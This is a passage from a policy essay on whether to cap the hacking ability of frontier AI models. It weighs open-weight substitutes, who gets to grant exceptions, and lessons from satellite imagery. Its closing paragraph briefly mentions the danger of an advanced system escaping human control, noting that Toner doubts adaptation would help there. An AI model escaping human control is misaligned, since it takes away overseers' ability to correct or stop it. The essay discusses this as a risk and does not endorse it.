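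The substitutes are not yet good enough to support this argument. According to SecureWorld's headline, GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs, but AISI and CAISI both rated it level with a closed model from February, before the large jump that came with Mythos. For some months, a limit on the best models did keep attackers from a capability they could not get elsewhere. After that, they could get it elsewhere, and the limit mostly restricted other users.

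A cap also gives power to whoever grants the exceptions. Anthropic chose Glasswing's named founding partners, most of which are among the world's largest technology companies. Z.ai used this to promote GLM-5.3 at its launch. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, summarise its view that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to a few closed companies. Z.ai had a product to sell, but the complaint is fair. Planet's customers had the same complaint in 2026, when the company alone decided which pictures of the war were in the public interest.

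AISI worries about open-weight models but also sees benefits in them, because users can run them privately and adapt them, and no supplier can change or withdraw them. Mozilla's report describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for its own language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Those models are far too weak to be affected by a cap on hacking ability, so they are an argument against a general ban on open weights, but a poor one against a narrow cap on the strongest models.

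Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail, and writes that she would not like our chances if several new dangers arrived within a few years. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is less confident that adapting over time would help if an advanced system escaped human control. The history of satellite imagery offers no lessons about that danger, because an image does no harm until a person uses it.
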